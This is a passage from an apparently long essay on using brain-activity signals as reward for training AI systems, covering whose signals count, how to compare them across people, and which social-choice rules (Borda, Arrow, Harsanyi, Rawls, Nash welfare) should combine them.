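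The questions can also be practical. In 2012, Owen's group asked Scott Routley, a Canadian man whom doctors had considered vegetative for 12 years, whether he was in pain, and his scans indicated that he was not. In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man with ALS who could no longer reliably move any part of his body, including his eyes. With electrodes implanted in his brain, he learned to select letters at about one a minute and used them to make requests, including for soup. This result calls for some caution because a journal had retracted an earlier paper in which some of the same researchers claimed to read yes-or-no answers from completely paralysed people with fNIRS.

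The patients in these studies made statements using brain activity instead of speech. None of the researchers inferred approval from a valuation signal. If having agency qualifies someone for a vote, these patients have as good a claim as anyone who speaks, and a developer who wants their views on sedation should ask them.

Patients who are aware but can't respond visibly are hard to identify. In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 353 patients who were asked to follow commands while fMRI, EEG or both recorded their brain activity. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) followed them in these tests. But of the 112 who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so in the tests, so a negative result is poor evidence that a patient has nothing to say. A patient who correctly answers a question about their father's name may still not understand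 a choice about treatment, and one who can answer only yes or no depends on someone else to ask the right question.

### The case of the dogs

Gregory Berns, a neuroscientist at Emory University, trained dogs to lie still in an fMRI scanner without restraints or sedation. In his group's first experiment, published in 2012, two dogs learned that one hand signal meant a treat and another meant none, and the caudate responded more to the treat signal. The following year, Berns argued in the *New York Times* that many things people enjoy that activate the human caudate also activate it in dogs. He took this as a sign that dogs have emotions comparable to a young child's, and proposed a limited form of legal personhood for animals with such brain responses.

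Inferring enjoyment from an active caudate is a reverse inference, with the usual weakness. His group's later work is better evidence, because it showed that the signal contained information about what a particular dog wanted. In 2016, the group compared 15 dogs' caudate responses to signals for food and for praise, then let the dogs choose between a bowl of food and their owner in a simple maze. Dogs whose brains responded relatively more to praise tended to go to their owner more often.

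The maze provided that information too, and people already knew without a scanner that dogs enjoy things, so Berns's moral argument would be nearly as strong without the brain data. A rule that gave standing to animals with the right scans would also favour species that can learn to lie still in a scanner. Baum is more concerned about livestock. A farm robot that learned only from managers might treat animals worse than the farmhands it replaced. One that also learned from the animals might treat them better or, in the extreme case, set them free. He accepts that scanning animals is possible, but designers don't know what it is like to be a cow and would have to make sweeping assumptions to interpret the scan.

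Giving each chicken the same weight as a human would also let chickens decide most questions, because more than 20 billion are alive at any time. Baum raises the same worry about AI systems with standing, since anyone could copy them in large numbers. A developer who uses neural signals only as evidence of interests can count a hen's pain without giving her an equal say about everything else.

### Leaving out responses instead of people

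Some people's brains show reward-related activity when others fail or suffer, as with the baseball fans and some of the prisoners in the experiments above. A developer could exclude such people, as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. Baum objects that someone must then define who is antisocial, and that ideas about conditions such as madness have changed a great deal over the centuries. Exclusion would also ignore the person's other interests, such as a callous resident's interest in not being drugged for the convenience of the staff.

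In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice should be left out of social welfare, but that the people who hold them should remain members of the moral community. He reasoned that utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards a sadist doesn't oblige anyone to help him hurt people.

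Goodin reached a similar conclusion in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued that we respect people's preferences because we respect people, which gives us a reason to ignore preferences for degrading them. He distinguished filters on inputs, which keep some preferences out of the calculation, from filters on outputs, such as rights, which rule out some results whatever people prefer.

Input filters are hard to apply to brain signals. If someone says "I want him to suffer," a developer knows what to exclude. But if her ventral striatum responds to news of a burglar's arrest, she may be pleased that he will suffer or relieved that her street is safe. Experimenters can sometimes separate the two, as the baseball study did by using the rival's games against a third team. A developer can't run such a comparison for every response, so output filters look more practical. For example, the care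 home's AI could have a rule against sedating anyone for convenience, even if the people scanned are pleased by a quiet corridor.

Someone still has to choose the filter, and the choice isn't obvious. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, but a resident who resents the staff for sedating her may have a legitimate complaint. In Huck's Missouri, respectable people would have called his sympathy for Jim an antisocial wish to rob Miss Watson.

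Yudkowsky refused to build in a filter because someone who wants to extrapolate compassion without hatred has already judged that compassion is better, and he wanted that judgement to come from humanity, not the programmers. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted that a selfish majority might permit the torture of newly created minds, since the majority would lose nothing by it. As a safeguard, the programmers, or a "Last Judge" they appointed, could refuse to let the AI proceed.

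Arbital adds a filter as a fallback. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would produce, then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result as a whole. If it rejects the result, it starts again without the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would lead them to act with no concern for anyone else. The new result goes through the same check, and a second rejection shuts the AI down. Arbital defends the filter as poetic justice, because anyone who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally leave out that part of his wishes.

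That is a clever answer to the egoist, but it doesn't remove the problem. The contributors now have a veto that nobody else has, and someone must decide what counts as concern for others. The answer also depends on knowing what a person would do with unchecked power, which a neural approval signal doesn't show.

Having no filter is also risky, even when very few people are malicious. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with an example in which people bargain over what the AI will do, knowing that if they fail to agree, a person picked at random will rule. Suppose 99% of people would make the world worth +1 to everyone else, and 1% would make it worth −100. The expected value of failing to agree is

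0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the malicious 1% can demand enormous concessions in return for agreeing. Averaging brain signals wouldn't let them make this threat, but the example shows that a malicious group's small size doesn't by itself protect everyone else.

### Estimating approval and being authorised

The most direct proposal to use brain scans in collective decisions comes from economics. People benefit from a public good, such as a park, whether or not they pay for it, so they have a reason to understate its value to them if their share of the cost depends on what they report. In an experiment described in a Caltech press release, Antonio Rangel, Ian Krajbich and colleagues used fMRI to remove that reason. They assigned each volunteer a value for an abstract good and paid them accordingly. Groups then decided whether to buy the good. Each volunteer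 reported a value while in the scanner, and paid a higher tax if the report didn't match what the scan indicated. Although the scans were noisy, volunteers did best by reporting honestly, and they did so 98% of the time once they understood the rules.

In this experiment the scan served as a check on what people said. Rangel went further and imagined that scans could one day replace a vote on funding a highway. Researchers would scan a random sample of the people who would benefit from it, and nobody would need to say anything. The experiment gives this idea little support, because the researchers knew what the good was worth to each volunteer only because they had assigned the values themselves, and nobody knows what a highway is worth to each person. A highway that destroys a wetland might be a particularly bad case, given what Khaw and colleagues found for environmental proposals.

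Random sampling is still a good way to estimate something. If half the population approves, a random sample of n people will usually land within this distance of the truth (95% of the time):

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and could represent the public better than an election in which only a third of people vote. But a weak decoder makes the sample much less precise. If the decoder reads each person correctly with probability q, and its errors are random, correcting for them multiplies the margin by 1 / (2q − 1). With q = 0.6, the margin grows fivefold to about 15 points, and getting it back to 3 would take 25,000 scans.

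Even a perfect estimate wouldn't authorise anyone to build the highway. If a polling company could predict every election exactly, most people would still want to hold elections, for good reason. A voter can hear the arguments and change her mind, vote against her own comfort because a plan is unfair to someone else, or refuse to take part. Voters can also remove a government that misuses its mandate. People in the sample did none of these things by having a neural response, and people outside it did none of them either.

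A random sample can have authority if people grant it. Jurors are chosen by lot, and their verdicts bind because the law gives them force and because jurors hear the evidence before deciding. The residents of the care home could likewise vote to let the AI set the lighting using brain signals from a random sample of residents, and keep the power to end the arrangement at any time.

Rangel's proposal also has a problem of standing, because his sample contains only people who would benefit from the highway. It leaves out people who would lose their homes to it and taxpayers who would never drive on it.

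Babies and animals can't authorise anything, so a developer who records them can at most claim to have estimated some of their interests. Berns had each dog's owner sign a consent form modelled on one for children, and the dogs were free to leave the scanner. This lets a dog refuse a scan, but it can't agree to how a developer later uses the recording.

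## Putting different people's signals on one scale

Once the care home's developer has chosen whose signals to use, the decoder turns the recordings into numbers. It gives 12 for one resident's response to a reply and 3 for another's. Adding these numbers treats the first resident as approving four times as much as the second. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's approval or welfare is greater than, equal to or less than another's. Brain data make such comparisons look easier than they are, because a microvolt is the same voltage for everyone.

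### Why a stronger signal need not mean stronger approval

Two people can approve of a reply equally and still produce very different signals. Bone conducts electricity poorly, so a thick skull weakens an EEG signal, and a loose electrode adds interference. fMRI and fNIRS signals depend on how readily blood vessels widen as well as on nerve cell activity. Coffee narrows those vessels, and they tend to respond less as people age. Some electrical responses also get smaller and slower with age.

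Medication is harder to correct for. A drug that acts on blood vessels may weaken someone's fMRI signal without changing how she feels about anything. An antipsychotic that blocks dopamine may weaken both her striatum's response and her enjoyment. Scaling her signal back up would correct an error in the first case, but in the second it might credit her with pleasure she didn't feel.

### How rescaling changes the winner

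Suppose three residents see three possible replies about the lunch menu, and the developer simply adds their signals. (There are other ways to combine them.)

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Second resident | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third resident | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 5 |

Reply A wins easily. If the developer first rescales each person's signals to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting that person's lowest signal and dividing by the gap between their highest and lowest, Rosa's signals become 1, 0.09 and 0, and the other two residents each have 0, 1 and 0.5. The totals are then 1.00, 2.09 and 1.00, so B wins.

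Many laboratories instead standardise each person's signals by subtracting her average and dividing by her standard deviation, which measures how widely her signals spread around that average. The totals are then −1.04 for A, 1.85 for B and −0.81 for C, so B wins again and A drops to last place.

Nobody's ranking of the replies has changed. Rescaling changed only how much one unit of Rosa's signal counts relative to one unit of anyone else's. Call that ratio k. A beats B when

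12k + 2 > 2k + 6

which means k must be above 0.4. Adding the raw signals sets k at 1. Giving everyone the same range sets it at 0.18, and giving everyone the same spread sets it at 0.16. Adding a constant to all of Rosa's signals would make no difference, since it would raise all three totals equally, so the only thing at issue is the size of her unit.

Whether k should be above 0.4 depends on why Rosa's signal is so strong. If she has a nut allergy and only reply A mentions the nuts in the curry, A ought to win, even though the other two people find the warning tedious. If instead she has a thin skull and found A mildly funny, B has the better claim, though the recordings could be identical in both cases.

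Standardising usefully stops one unusually strong recording from dominating a study of the pattern that people share. But when the output is a reward, standardising is also a moral choice, because it treats everyone as caring equally about these replies.

Standardising also gives full weight to recordings that are mostly noise. Suppose two more residents join, whose headsets mostly pick up muscle twitches, and each has signals of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for A, B and C. Adding these raw signals would barely change the totals. Standardising spreads them as widely as everyone else's, and the totals become 1.41 for A, −0.60 for B and −0.81 for C. A now wins because of the twitches, even if both newcomers prefer B.

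More generally, suppose a person's signal is her approval v plus unrelated noise e. Standardising multiplies her approval by

1 / √[Var(v) + Var(e)]

Suppose a person's signal is the sum of her approval, v, and independent noise, e, and is divided by its total standard deviation. If Var(v) is 1 and there is no noise, her approval keeps its full weight. If Var(e) is 9, its weight falls to 0.32, and noise makes up 90% of the variation in what she contributes. A developer could instead use repeated recordings to estimate the standard deviation of her approval alone, and divide by that. This would restore her weight but add all the noise to the total. Shrinking noisy recordings would reduce the noise, but the people with the worst recordings would lose influence, and bad recordings are more common in some groups than in others.

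### Whether anyone can compare two minds

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought that no observation could settle what k should be. He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound gives a rich man less satisfaction than it gives a poor man, so moving a pound from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that a person values each additional unit of something less than the last, but he denied that this lets anyone compare two people's satisfaction.

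We can find out whether a man prefers bread or beer at certain prices by asking him or watching what he buys. But asking can't settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000 if each claims to have more. Neither can look into the other's mind to compare. Testing their blood, Robbins wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". The same objection applies to fMRI, which mainly measures changes in blood oxygen.

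Robbins knew that people compare each other's satisfaction every day. For public purposes, he was willing to assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, but he regarded this as a convention. He thought that if someone claimed members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we could call the claim hateful but couldn't prove it false.

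Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that a comparison can be meaningful even if we often get it wrong. People's tastes differ because their genes, upbringing and experiences differ, but the same psychological laws apply to everyone. He writes the utility of person i in position A as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ lists the personal characteristics that explain why her tastes differ from other people's, and V stands for the shared laws. Nobody knows V, so people use rough estimates of it, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. Harsanyi expects these estimates to lead to mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He also admits he might never be able to tell whether admirers of some obscure form of abstract art enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

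On this view, the man who claims that his caste feels ten times as much satisfaction has to explain why the usual laws don't apply to it. If he can't point to any difference in behaviour, anatomy or history, he is claiming a difference that nobody can observe. Robbins is right that this doesn't refute him, but it is a good reason not to believe him.

Amartya Sen offered another reply in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Under a wide range of exchange rates between people, the burning of Rome lowered total welfare even if Nero enjoyed it, so we don't need an exact rate to say that it did. In the lunch example, if the evidence put k between 0.5 and 2, A would win throughout that range. If it only narrowed k to between 0.1 and 2, the developer couldn't choose between A and B, but could still reject C, because all three residents respond more strongly to B.

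Some neuroscientists think brain scans can help compare utilities between people. Scientific American's *Money Talks* describes an experiment in which Philippe Tobler and colleagues at Cambridge showed 14 people a series of abstract shapes, one of which always came before a picture of a 20-pence coin. Participants could take a coin home if they predicted it correctly. Poorer people learned the pattern in about 12 trials and richer people in about 35. In the scanner, the poorer participants also showed more activity in the midbrain and striatum. Tobler says the results challenge the view that utilities can't be compared between people, though he thinks money may be an especially easy case.

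This is close to the claim about rich and poor that Robbins said nobody could test, and a supporter of redistribution would expect the result. But it supports the claim only if a given amount of striatal activity means the same amount of satisfaction in a rich person as in a poor one. Some participants with no income were students, who may also have been younger, with more responsive blood vessels. Activity in these regions also reflects other people's gains as well as a person's own. In an experiment announced by Caltech, the brain's reward centres responded more strongly when a poor person received money than when a rich person did, even in the rich person's brain.

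So neuroscience largely replaces the assumption that equal incomes give equal satisfaction with the assumption that equal brain activity means equal satisfaction. This is still some progress, because researchers can find out whether Rosa has a thin skull, and can narrow the range for k by ruling out explanations like this.

### Raw intensity and the utility monster

A developer who has to choose a scale has at least five options.

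| Method | What it treats as equal between people | k for Rosa | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw intensity | One unit of signal | 1 | A |
| Equal range | The gap between best and worst | 0.18 | B |
| Equal variance | The spread around the average | 0.16 | B |
| Noticeable differences | The smallest difference a person notices | 0.5 if her threshold is twice the others', 0.25 if it is four times theirs | A or B |
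| Common experience | The response to one shared event | 0.5 if she responds twice as strongly, 0.25 if four times | A or B |

Raw intensity is the only one of these options that counts Rosa's allergy in full without further measurement. It assumes that the instruments work equally well on everyone and that equal activity means equal approval.

Even if both assumptions were true, a problem that Robert Nozick raised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) would remain. He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from anything it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. A rule that maximises total utility would give the monster everything. Some utilitarians accept this. They argue that the monster's gains are real and that we object only because we can't imagine feelings so much stronger than our own.

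That reply doesn't help much with brain signals, because a person can become a utility monster by accident. If one volunteer's signals are 100 times as large as everyone else's for purely technical reasons, she can outvote 99 people who disagree with her.

### Equal range and equal variance

Equal range protects the other residents from this. It assumes that the gap between the best and worst reply matters equally to everyone, or at least that fairness requires treating people as though it did. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that if utility means only strength of preference, equal range is the only way to compare different people's utilities.

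Sen thought the case for equal range was dubious because other methods look just as even-handed, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and making her utilities add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, also rejects equal range but argues that some methods are better than others. The paper is mainly about weighing rival moral theories, which raises the same mathematical problem as weighing people.

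Its objection to equal range also applies to people. Suppose Vera's brain gives its lowest response to any reply with a spelling mistake and its highest to every other reply. Omar's brain responds similarly to most replies, but its signal drops sharply for a rare reply that recommends a fatal dose and rises sharply for one that could save his life. Equal range gives the difference between a reply with a spelling mistake and one without for Vera the same weight as the difference between death and rescue for Omar.

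Another method, which the forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-mean normalisation, makes the gap between a person's best and average options the same size for everyone. This gives someone who hates a few replies and is content with the rest more influence than someone who loves a few and is unimpressed by the rest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the method because they see no reason to treat these mirror-image preferences differently.

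They tentatively favour equal variance, which is what standardising produces, on the grounds that it gives everyone an equal say. Someone who responds identically to every reply has no influence on which one wins. They therefore measure a person's say by how far her responses are from the nearest set of identical responses. For Rosa, that set is 5, 5, 5, and the distance is

√[(12 − 5)² + (2 − 5)² + (1 − 5)²] = √74 ≈ 8.6

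For each of the other two, the nearest set is 2, 2, 2, and the distance is √2, or about 1.4. Before rescaling, Rosa therefore has about six times as much say as either of them. For a fixed number of replies, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising one equalises the other. A different measure of distance would give a different method, and one natural choice gives the equal-range method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their measure isn't obviously the right one.

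They also don't claim that rescaling is better than other ways of comparing people. A developer could rescale because she thinks everyone's feelings vary by the same amount, because she wants to limit the influence of people with very strong feelings, or because she thinks there is no fact about how one person's feelings compare with another's. The second reason seems the most defensible here, since people, unlike theories, can complain of unfair treatment.

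Equal variance needs an exception for someone who doesn't care at all. Her standard deviation is zero, so she can't be standardised by dividing by it, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave her responses as they are. This works in theory but not with an EEG, which never gives exactly the same reading three times. A resident who doesn't care about the lunch menu might have signals of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.00, and standardising would give that tiny variation as much weight as anyone else's preferences.

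Under both methods, a person's influence also depends on which replies she sees. Suppose the developer adds an abusive reply D, which produces a signal of 1 from Rosa and −19 from each of the other two residents. Nobody would choose D, but it widens their ranges from 2 to 22. Differences between ordinary replies now count for much less on their scales, and A beats B by 2.82 to 2.09. The equal-variance method also switches its choice from B to A.

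Scaling signals across many decisions together, rather than separately for each one, reduces this problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this approach because separate scaling can lead to cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in successive choices. Scaling across decisions also allows some to matter more to a person than others. If the developer standardised Rosa's signals over a thousand replies, her response to the nut warning could still stand out. But somebody would have to choose the thousand replies, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that their version would be hard to apply.

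Scaling each person's signals over many decisions still ignores that some people have more at stake overall than others. A resident whom the AI may sedate would have the same total influence as a curtain supplier with mild views about quiet corridors. Giving the resident more influence would require a different method or openly weighting her signals more heavily.

### Counting noticeable differences

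In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in the smallest increments a person can notice, a unit that doesn't depend on anyone's range. "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable," he wrote. If Rosa can notice ten steps of improvement between two lunches and her neighbour can notice three, the difference counts for more with Rosa. Ng uses this idea in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparing people's welfare.

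Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, show how to find the unit from people's choices. A person can't tell whether she prefers coffee with ten grains of sugar or eleven, though she can tell none from a spoonful. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change she detects reliably, usually 75% of the time in psychology experiments. If uᵢ is person i's utility and δᵢ is her threshold, she prefers x to y when

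uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ

Dividing a person's utility by δᵢ, the smallest difference in utility she can notice, measures it in noticeable steps. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that when a choice changes what only one person gets, society should prefer an option exactly when she does and ignore any difference she can't notice. From this, they prove that society should add up everyone's steps.

The results often match common sense. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park, so she gets the nearer space. A hundred pounds makes many noticeable differences to a poor family and perhaps none to a rich one. But the rule treats one noticeable step for Rosa as equal to one for everyone else, an equality that Robbins said nobody could observe. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that their rule makes this comparison implicitly.

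They also give a counterexample. A connoisseur can notice many differences between a fine wine and a cheap one that a novice can't, so the connoisseur gets the fine wine, even though she may have acquired her palate because she could afford good wine. They reply that the novice could learn too, so giving him some of the fine wine now might produce more noticeable differences over a lifetime. This answer is reasonable for someone with time to learn, but not for a resident in her last year.

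This method has two further difficulties for an AI trained on brain signals. Its proof depends on changing what one person gets while everyone else's share stays the same, but a shared chatbot's manner changes for all its users together. The developer must also measure the differences Rosa can notice, not those the decoder can detect. A bad headset blurs small differences, so the decoder would find fewer steps in her recording and she would lose influence. Standardising would hide the bad recording by stretching it to full size.

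### Calibrating on a common experience

The developer could also give everyone the same experience, such as a sip of sugar water, and divide each person's signals by their response to it. If a thin skull doubles Rosa's measured response to both the sugar and the replies, the division cancels the doubling, which would remain in a comparison of raw intensity. But the method assumes that everyone values the sugar equally, and a hungry person values it more than someone who dislikes sweet things.

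Money would be a worse choice. Suppose a coin produces a signal of 4 in a poor resident and 1 in a rich one, while a reply produces a signal of 4 in both. Dividing each person's signal for the reply by their signal for the coin makes the poor resident's approval count as 1 and the rich one's as 4. If Tobler's result holds up, calibrating on money would reduce poor people's influence because money matters more to them. A person's response to money can also depend on what other people get. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), pairs of people in neighbouring scanners earned money for correct answers, and their responses changed with what the other person was paid.

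Calibration is better used to correct the instruments, without trying to equate anyone's pleasure. Researchers can ask people to hold their breath, which widens blood vessels in the brain, and estimate how strongly each person's fMRI signal responds to blood flow. They can use a structural scan to estimate how much someone's skull weakens her EEG. A would still win if such corrections cut Rosa's signals by half, but B would win if they cut them by two-thirds. For the resident on an antipsychotic, the developer would still have to decide whether her weak response is a measurement problem or a loss of pleasure. If she can answer, the best way to find out is probably to ask her.

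## Combining many people's signals into one reward

Even if everyone's signals are measured on a fair scale, the developer still has to choose a rule for combining them, and that choice can change which option ranks highest.

Take 100 people who compare two replies, X and Y. Sixty of them mildly prefer X, with strength 1, and forty strongly prefer Y, with strength 3. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices scores X higher, by

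ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the developer instead adds up how strongly people prefer each reply, Y wins by 120 to 60. The reward model doesn't reflect this because each person only said which reply was better, not by how much.

Brain signals might supply the missing strengths of preference, if these can be compared between people. In Donoso's objective, the brain term would favour Y by an average of 0.6 per person, so Y would win overall once the weight α exceeded about 0.68. But rescaling each person's signals to the same range could undo this, because with only two replies it makes every preference equally strong. The brain term would then favour X by 0.2, and the 100 recordings would provide no more information than a vote.

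### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay their fees, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most customers but much worse for the students who need the money.

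Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a flexible enough model trained on people's pooled choices ranks outputs in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another randomly chosen output. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this rule favours outputs that most people find acceptable over outputs that divide them. The result can be a sensible compromise or a bland output.

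The Borda count also depends on which other outputs the developer generated. For example, the developer might add a slightly clumsier copy of Y, which all 100 people rank just below Y. X beats both Y and the copy by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. Y gets 40% against X and 100% against its copy, so its average is 70%. The reward model now ranks Y first, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

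Here the copy helps the people with strong preferences only by accident. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so accidents like this could be common. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an output less weight when it has close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two outputs must be to count as close.

A reward model can do worse than the Borda count in two ways. First, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. Second, a reward model must use a limited set of features to score outputs that nobody has compared. Researchers have proved that some simple models of this kind can rank one output above another even when everyone prefers the second. A model that predicts brain responses from limited features could make the same mistake.

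### Arrow's theorem and comparable strengths

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should choose the combining rule openly. In one of their designs, a jury ranks the outputs, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an output, and a chosen rule combines the predictions. Decoded brain signals would fit the second design well if the developer kept each person's signal separate until the combining step.

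The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins. Under instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and moves its votes to those voters' next choices, A wins. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which makes a circle. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins.

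In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The rule must work for any set of rankings and never produce a circle, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. And the group's order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of C. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always decides.

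The Borda count breaks the last condition. In the table it ranks C first, B second and A last, but if nobody had generated A, B would have beaten C by 13 to 10.

Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank things. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when a rule also uses the strength of each person's preferences, if nothing fixes how one person's scale relates to another's. The rule then has to give the same answer however the developer stretches each scale. The problem would therefore remain even if a decoder measured perfectly that Rosa prefers A to B twice as strongly as she prefers B to C. Solving it requires comparing the strength of Rosa's preferences with that of her neighbours', and brain data needed extra assumptions to make that comparison.

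### Adding up, or protecting the worst-off

If people's strengths are comparable, summing them is a natural rule, and Harsanyi gave a famous argument for it in 1955. Assume that each person's preferences follow the standard theory of choice between gambles, called expected utility theory, and that the group's preferences do too. Assume also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

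W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem has been influential because a strong conclusion follows from mild assumptions. But it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, so weighting people equally requires a separate argument and a way to compare their utilities.

The theorem also applies only to utilities that describe how people choose between gambles. For a brain signal to qualify, a person's signal for an even chance of two outcomes should lie halfway between their signals for the two outcomes. A signal that responds to surprise would probably fail this test. The failure would matter because many signals flatten out at high values. If a preference of strength 3 produces a signal of only 1.4 while a preference of strength 1 produces a signal of 1, the forty people who prefer Y contribute 56 and the sixty who prefer X contribute 60, so X wins even though the decoder treats everyone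 the same way.

Adding up signals also raises the problem from the care home, where many people's mild pleasure in a quiet corridor could outweigh the residents' misery at being sedated. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are fair only if they benefit its least advantaged members. A developer could borrow this idea and choose the reply that leaves the worst-off person best off. Applying it to chatbots would extend Rawls's view considerably, because he was writing about institutions and measured advantage by things like income and opportunities, not satisfaction.

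To apply such a rule, the developer has to know how well off people are, and strengths of preference don't show this. In both of the following versions of the 60/40 example, the sixty gain 1 from X and the forty gain 3 from Y.

| | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, reply X | 6 | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| Case 1, reply Y | 5 | 4 | 460 | 4 |
| Case 2, reply X | 2 | 5 | 320 | 2 |
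| Case 2, reply Y | 1 | 8 | 380 | 1 |

The sum favours Y by 60 in both cases. Protecting the worst-off means choosing Y in the first case and X in the second, where the people with strong preferences are already comfortable. This choice depends on people's baselines, which don't affect the sum. Researchers usually measure EEG and fMRI responses as changes from a baseline, so they show how a reply affected someone, not how well her life is going. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off would learn more from residents' medical records and conversations with them.

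Noise is a further problem for a rule that uses the lowest reading. Averaging 100 readings cancels much of the random error, but the lowest of 100 is likely to have a large negative error. If 100 people approve equally and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest reading will typically be about 2.5 below the truth. The AI would then learn to please whoever's headset most understated their approval. Comparing group averages would reduce this problem, but it would hide a badly off person in a comfortable group.

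One compromise between the two rules, called Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first reply because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

One comparison from each person can't support a rule that accounts for how strongly people prefer one reply to another. If people split evenly between two replies, they might all be indifferent, or half might passionately oppose the other half, and the data would look the same. Recent theoretical work shows that two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell these situations apart, under fairly mild assumptions. Response times also contain information about how strong preferences are. A developer should probably ask each person a second question and time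 the answers before using brain scans to measure how much people care.

### How much is lost by counting choices

So far the 60 and the 40 have always picked the reply they prefer. Real people waver, especially when they don't care much, and this can make their pooled choices reflect how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the usual reward-model formula to each person separately, and multiplies the gap between that person's utilities for two replies by a number β, which measures how decisively people choose. With β at 1, each of the sixty picks X about 73% of the time, while each of the forty picks Y about 95% of the time. The choices of the sixty, who care less, partly cancel out, so X gets only 46% of all choices and Y wins. With β at 3, X gets 57% and wins again, because the more decisively people choose, the less their choices show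 how much they care.

Gölz and colleagues ask how bad this can get. They define distortion as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy a method actually learns, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With utilities between 0 and 1 and one comparison from each person, they proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

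This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10.

Their proof sets a minority with a strong preference against a majority with a mild one. Let β be 5, and suppose there are many possible replies. About 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. On average, the special reply is worth 0.20 and every other reply is worth 0.08. Yet in comparisons, the minority's near-certain choice of the special reply exactly balances the majority's slight lean against it, and every reply wins half the time. The developer could not identify the special reply from any amount of such data, even though it is about two and a half times as good as the rest on average.

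Gölz and colleagues show that for large β, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount. When training must also keep the AI close to a reference version, as in Donoso's objective, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

They found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. For the 23 people in the table above, it gives reply A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, so the Borda winner, C, is given least often. Choosing answers at random seems reasonable for a poem but odd for medical advice.

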